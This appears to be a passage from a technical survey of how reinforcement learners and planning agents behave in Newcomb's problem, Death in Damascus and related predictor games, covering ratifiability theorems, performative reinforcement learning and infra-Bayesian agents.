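The usual figures give the same pattern. Suppose the predictor samples a forecast from the agent's probabilities but reverses it one time in ten. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Two-boxing is $1,000 better at any given *p*, but the policy's average payoff rises from $101,000 when *p* is 0 to $900,000 when *p* is 1.

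### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each act brings in each state. When there is only one state, the agent updates its estimate for an act each time it performs it:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With several states, the rule also counts the rewards the agent expects later.

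The agent mostly picks the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another. An *ε-greedy* agent explores with a small probability ε. A *softmax* agent gives every act some probability, and acts with higher estimates get more. A setting called the temperature controls how random its choices are, and designers usually lower it over time.

The main theorem has two conditions:

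- **Greedy in the limit.** The probability that the agent picks an act with a clearly lower estimate than the best one approaches zero.
- **Accurate in the limit.** If the agent's policy settles down, its estimates approach the true average rewards under that policy, even for acts it has almost stopped taking.

If both hold, the agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Here, a policy is ratifiable if every act the agent might choose under it has the highest average reward when the agent follows that policy.

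To prove this, suppose the agent settles on a policy under which some act is worse than the best one by δ. Its estimates eventually become accurate enough to put that act at least δ/2 below the best. A greedy agent then takes the act less and less often, so the policy it settles on gives that act zero probability.

Bell and colleagues prove that common learning rules meet the accuracy condition if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each act in each state, tries every act infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. Rewards and transitions must also change continuously with the policy. Nozick's rule against randomizing breaks this last requirement, because an agent that explored at all would never find the million.

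These learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, though philosophers dispute whether rational choices must be ratifiable. In the Newcomb case, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A softmax agent that starts out evenly divided finds that taking one box pays 5 on average and taking both pays 10. As it shifts toward two-boxing, both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. If the agent settles, it settles on two-boxing and earns 5, when it could have earned 10 by consistently one-boxing.

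The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if the opponent always has the same policy as the learner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 1 + 4*p*, where *p* is now the probability that each player cooperates. The learner can settle only on defection, which earns 1, although always cooperating would earn 3.

Some games have several ratifiable policies. Suppose two players with the same policy get a reward of 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so a learner may settle on B even though A gives a higher reward.

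### A predictor who forecasts the act

These results depend on what the predictor forecasts. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, he forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way he fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that such a problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, since an act's average reward does not depend on the policy. With the 90% predictor, one-boxing pays far more on average, so the same learner settles on one box if it explores enough.

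*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had already tested standard learners in a version of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. The learners learned to choose the acts with the highest expected utility.

The learner uses the same method in both versions and does not model what its acts cause. The results differ because an act is evidence about the box only if the predictor forecasts that particular act. If he knows only the policy, then given the policy, the act adds no evidence about the box, as with Eells's metatickle, so evidential reasoning about the act also favors two boxes.

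Bell and colleagues consider the policy version more realistic for AI. A program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code may know the probabilities without knowing what it will do on a given occasion.

### Agents that stop exploring

If an agent stops exploring, its estimates may be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues prove that it must then settle on a *weakly ratifiable* policy, one in which all the acts the agent might choose have the same average reward. An act that the policy never takes may be better.

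Any policy that always chooses the same act, including one-boxing, meets this condition. An agent can therefore keep taking one box if it stops exploring before it learns that taking both would pay more. Depending on when it stops, it could just as easily keep taking both.

Some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. Suppose one act's reward is always 1 higher than another's, but both rewards are reduced by 100(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is the probability of choosing the better act. The best policy sets *p* at 0.505. No learner of this type can settle on this policy, because the two acts have unequal rewards.

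### Learning that never settles

If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. If survival is worth 10, this policy earns 5 on average, more than always choosing the same city. An ε-greedy agent can't settle on this policy because it always strongly favors one city.

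The agent also does very badly while it switches back and forth between favoring one city and the other. If it explores by choosing the less favored city 1% of the time, and Death draws his forecast from its current policy, it survives only when its choice differs from the forecast, which happens about 2% of the time. Spending half its days in each city over the long run doesn't help, because Death's forecast depends on which city it currently favors.

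Softmax agents can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 trials for each of many cooling schedules, the agent reliably learned this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly does not always make it settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each act with probability 1/3. Near that policy, whichever act the agent takes slightly more often also yields slightly more reward, so learning moves the agent away from the policy. They prove that in this problem, with probability 1, a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero never settles.

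Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that ε-greedy agents also never settle in a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In simulations, the agents kept switching among the three moves, and the cycles grew longer and longer.

An agent that never settles on one act may still take each act a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners whose exploration fades away, every act that keeps a lasting share must pay the same to an agent that always takes it. The two cities meet this condition because each pays nothing to an agent that always goes there. Always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5, so only one of these acts can keep a lasting share.

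A learning agent need not end up mostly two-boxing. Consider an ε-greedy agent that estimates each action's value as its average past reward, and suppose it has nearly always taken one box, for about 10 each time. When it explores, taking both boxes yields 15, so two-boxing soon looks better and it switches. The predictor responds, two-boxing now yields 5, and its average drops back below 10. The agent returns to one box until further exploration raises the average again. About half of its two-boxing rewards are therefore 15 and half are 5, so it takes both boxes about twice as often as it explores. If it explores 1% of the time, it takes one box about 98% of the time, though it never settles on doing so. An agent that starts by mostly taking both boxes will probably continue, because taking one box then yields almost nothing.

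### Learning about whole policies

These failures occur because the learners estimate the value of acts. A learner could instead try a whole policy for a while and record what it earns. In the Newcomb case, it would find that raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its average reward from 7.5 to 8. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier work, such learners end up with the best policy among those considered. They also mention programs that learn to predict a policy's value, but do not know how practical these would be.

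A related field, *performative reinforcement learning*, began with a 2023 paper by Debmalya Mandal and colleagues. It too studies environments that respond to the agent's policy, such as a recommender system whose users change their habits. Researchers there distinguish two goals:

- A *performatively stable* policy is the best one for the environment that it creates.
- A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it.

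In the Newcomb case, always taking both boxes is stable, but always taking one is optimal. The usual method is to deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, deploy that one, and repeat. Here it would lead to taking both boxes after one round, because taking both is better whatever the opaque box contains.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm compares the total rewards of slightly different policies, taking into account how the environment responds to each, and moves toward the better ones. They prove that it gets close to the optimum in a reasonable time if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and the agent receives a bonus for randomizing that is large compared with the environment's response. This bonus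 changes which policy is optimal, so the resulting policy will not be completely predictable.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes nothing about how the environment responds and lets the agent draw a policy at random for each episode. Mandal proves that the agent can reach a weak, local form of stability, but that full stability is sometimes impossible even with random draws.

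Mandal tests for full stability by evaluating a rival policy in the environment that the deployed policy created, without the changes the rival would cause. A two-boxer compares acts in the same way. When the deployed policy takes one box with probability *p*, it earns 5 + 5*p*, while always taking both would earn 5 + 10*p* by this test. The gap is 5*p*, so any policy that gives one-boxing a positive probability, including a mixed one, is unstable.

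### Planning with a model of the predictor

Other researchers give the agent a model of its environment and ask how it should plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018; first published in 2015) extends the two theories to agents that act repeatedly. Everitt and his colleagues found two natural versions of EDT, in which the agent treats either its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. They proved that the corresponding versions of CDT are identical, because intervening on a later act provides no evidence about what happens now.

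The two versions of EDT lead to different choices in a case involving a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Under both versions, the agent should not pet the kitten, since petting would be evidence of infection. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence already takes its plan not to pet as a sign of health, so it skips the doctor. An agent that uses only its next act as evidence goes to the doctor. Everitt and colleagues judge theories by how much utility they bring, and conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer, because CDT does poorly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does poorly in the parasite cases.

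In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies directly. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose models cannot fully describe the world. When the agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case.

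Each member of the set combines a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight λ and a fixed amount *b*. It assigns a reward function *f* the value λE_μ[*f*] + *b*. At each step the agent does the following:

1. For each policy on a finite list, it calculates the value under every member of the set and keeps the lowest.
2. It chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and draws an act from it. The environment receives both the policy and the act.
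3. It updates the set after seeing what happens. Rewards expected in histories that it can now rule out go into *b*, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)*p* + (1 − α). The policy's average reward is then

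10[(2α − 1)*p* + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*),

which rises with *p* if α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, it rises from $2 for always taking both boxes to $9 for always taking one. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above the threshold and both below it.

This test shows less than it may seem to, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had nothing to learn and no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to handle, so any agent that compared the average rewards of whole policies would have made the same choices. Even a causal theorist would choose one-boxing here, because the predictor reads the policy after the agent has chosen it.

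Their other tests concern uncertainty and include no predictor. In one, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses these probabilities at each step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian agent might choose either arm, depending on its prior, but with a uniform prior it would also choose the second.

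In another test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always take the act with the highest expected value. Regret is how much more an agent could have earned if it had known the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
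|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that follows from a badly mistaken prior, but its caution is costly when most worlds are safe.

### Repeated games with a perfect predictor

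The forum post *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers an infra-Bayesian agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor. In its model, the state of the world includes the policy the predictor expects. If the agent departs from that policy, this counts as a contradiction, and what follows has zero probability. A contradiction cannot add to the agent's losses, so the worst case for a two-boxer is that the predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the box empty. One-boxing reliably brings the million. To have low regret, an agent that includes this model among its hypotheses must therefore learn to take one box.

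This method fails in Drescher's version with transparent boxes. Suppose the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full, but the predictor expects it to take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent never gets to show that the prediction is wrong. In the worst case it always sees an empty box, whatever it would have done with a full one, and the best it can do is take both boxes for $1,000.

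A small amount of noise solves the problem. Suppose that in each round the predictor fills the large box with probability ε even when he expects the agent to take both. An agent that then takes only the full box contradicts his prediction. The probability that it gets no such chance in *n* rounds is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below 1% after 500 rounds if ε is 1%. Over enough rounds, the best policy is therefore to take only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, as FDT recommends.
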